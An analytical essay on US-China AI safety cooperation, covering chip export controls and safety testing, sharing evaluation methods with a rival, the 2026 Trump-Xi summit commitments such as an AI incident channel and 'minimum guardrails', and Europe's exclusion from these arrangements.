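In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, recorded before the May summit, the host Jordan Schneider imagined a Chinese laboratory matching Anthropic's Mythos in nine months. He suggested that by then other countries might have fixed the flaws such a model can find, leaving China with the most unrepaired systems. Criminals could then use a Chinese model to attack Chinese water treatment plants. If he is right, the Chinese government has a selfish reason to test its companies' models for more than political content.

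### Do chip controls reduce safety testing?

Some Chinese participants in discussions with Americans say that US chip controls leave too little computing power for safety testing. The claim has some logic, because a given set of tests needs about the same computing power at any company. If the tests take 0.1 percent of an American company's computing power, which is close to Alexander's estimate of the share they use directly, they would take 0.7 percent at a Chinese company with one-seventh as much. That share is larger, but the Chinese company could still spare it.

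Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment gave ChinaTalk a more convincing explanation. Chinese developers have so many regulatory requirements that they don't add much voluntary testing for frontier risks. American developers have historically had few legal duties and have put more effort into voluntary tests.

Beijing has also chosen to cause part of the chip shortage. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at President Biden's National Security Council, said in the same conversation that Chinese regulators were stopping laboratories from buying Nvidia chips they wanted. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under licence. Bessent has an interest in blaming Beijing, but his account fits Gewirtz's. The American controls still matter, because the H200 is not Nvidia's best chip. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules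 on advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent.

The controls probably limit safety work that needs a lot of computing power, such as constant monitoring of agents or large alignment experiments, but they don't explain why companies with enough chips to release hundreds of models publish so few test results.

### Sharing methods with a rival

The Cold War offers a precedent for sharing safety technology. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without a code. American officials described the idea openly, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy it, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. But in the 1990s the Clinton administration refused a Chinese request for help with such locks, fearing that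 helping would reveal too much about how American warheads work.

Both decisions make sense, because a government can persuade a rival that locks are worthwhile while revealing very little, but explaining how to build one into a warhead may reveal a lot. AI testers have a similar choice. A government could tell its rival to check whether models can design new pathogens, and describe in general terms how to run that check, without handing over the test questions and answers.

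The details of a test are sensitive because developers can train models on them. For example, if a test uses a set of software flaws to measure how well a model can attack computers, a developer could train a model on those flaws to raise its score. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that testers disagree somewhat about this problem, but he concluded from talking to them that the two countries could still share fairly high-level information about how they test.

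*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own models because this serves its national security whatever the other does. Officials would exchange information about new threats and about ways to detect and reduce dangerous capabilities. Experts outside government would separately discuss less sensitive subjects. Sheehan regards binding agreements as a bonus because he doubts that the two governments could reach any with real force now.

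The proposal doesn't depend on trust. Americans can't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a danger very seriously, but detailed questions may show whether those officials have thought about it and built the necessary tests. Sheehan admits that officials who understand a danger won't necessarily act on it. Americans could also learn from China, which has four years' experience of registering models, testing them and writing technical standards.

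He suggests that a technique that made models 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. If "25 percent safer" means that the chance of an accident falls by a quarter, and "2 percent more capable" means that each accident does 2 percent more damage, then the expected damage falls by nearly 24 percent (1.02 × 0.75 = 0.765). By this measure, the technique would be worth sharing even if it made models 30 percent more capable.

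Few American officials would agree to that, because they also worry about what China would do deliberately with a better model. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much military or economic advantage to give up to prevent accidents. Nobody can precisely measure the risk of accidents or the advantage given up, so negotiators would have to judge each technique separately.

The two sides may also want to discuss different dangers. Sheehan said that Americans quickly bring up the risk of terrorists making biological weapons, while Chinese experts have been more sceptical of it. His "half-baked take" was that China feels less threatened by foreign terrorists. Gewirtz disagreed, attributing the difference to Chinese assumptions about how much AI adds to existing weapons. If Gewirtz is right, sharing evidence about what models can do might change Chinese priorities.

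### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Gewirtz recalled that Chinese officials were at first unenthusiastic about the Biden administration's attempts to discuss AI safety. The Trump administration then dismissed the subject, and took it more seriously only after Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November.

| Meeting | What one or both governments announced | Result by early December |
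|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A government dialogue on AI | A first discussion in September, during trade talks |
| Washington, September | A channel for AI incidents; a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November | No published rules for the channel; no public report of a formal November session |
| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails"; human involvement in military decisions | No published definition of either |

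China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place in the United States during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That setting makes it easier to exchange safety promises for concessions on tariffs or chips. Sheehan warned against this in July, arguing that the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials wanted only looser export controls, because a half-hearted concession wouldn't make any model safer.

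On the morning of the 24 September Washington meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and that China felt the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the summit. Two days later, the governments announced the incident channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said the new dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

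The plans became more specific on 10 November, when Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is close to what Sheehan had proposed, but there is no public evidence that officials have compared any tests yet.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI. He added that they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and wouldn't allow it.

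The next day, Bessent described a more concrete agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This would considerably extend the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Its scope is unclear because AsiaOne quotes Bessent referring both to "any military decisions" and to "major military actions". An agreement that covered only major actions would allow an autonomous drone to choose a minor target.

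*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the account from China's state news agency, Xinhua. The account reports Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, but it doesn't mention a military agreement. Governments often leave things out of such summaries, so the omission doesn't prove Bessent wrong. But without a shared text, nobody outside the talks can tell what China accepted.

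The incident channel is the most practical result so far and the easiest to test. Either government should be able to promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

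Gaps in both countries' reporting rules could keep either government from learning of an incident in time to warn the other. Each government would also have to admit a weakness to its main rival. Agreeing in advance on a short list of incidents that always require a call would make it harder for either government to stay silent.

### Europe's place in the talks

The dialogue and the incident channel include only the United States and China, not the European Union or Britain. Europe had a more central role in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and persuaded the United States, China and the EU to sign a joint declaration on AI risks.

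An American or Chinese warning might therefore not reach the EU or Britain in time, even if the model was in use there. Britain is more likely to hear informally, because its AI Security Institute works with American testers and assessed Kimi K3 with them. The EU has less of this informal access, but its AI Office may learn of some American incidents before the US government does, because the AI Act requires companies to report them. The office could offer to exchange that information for alerts from the channel, but it would first have to work out how much of a company's confidential report it could share.
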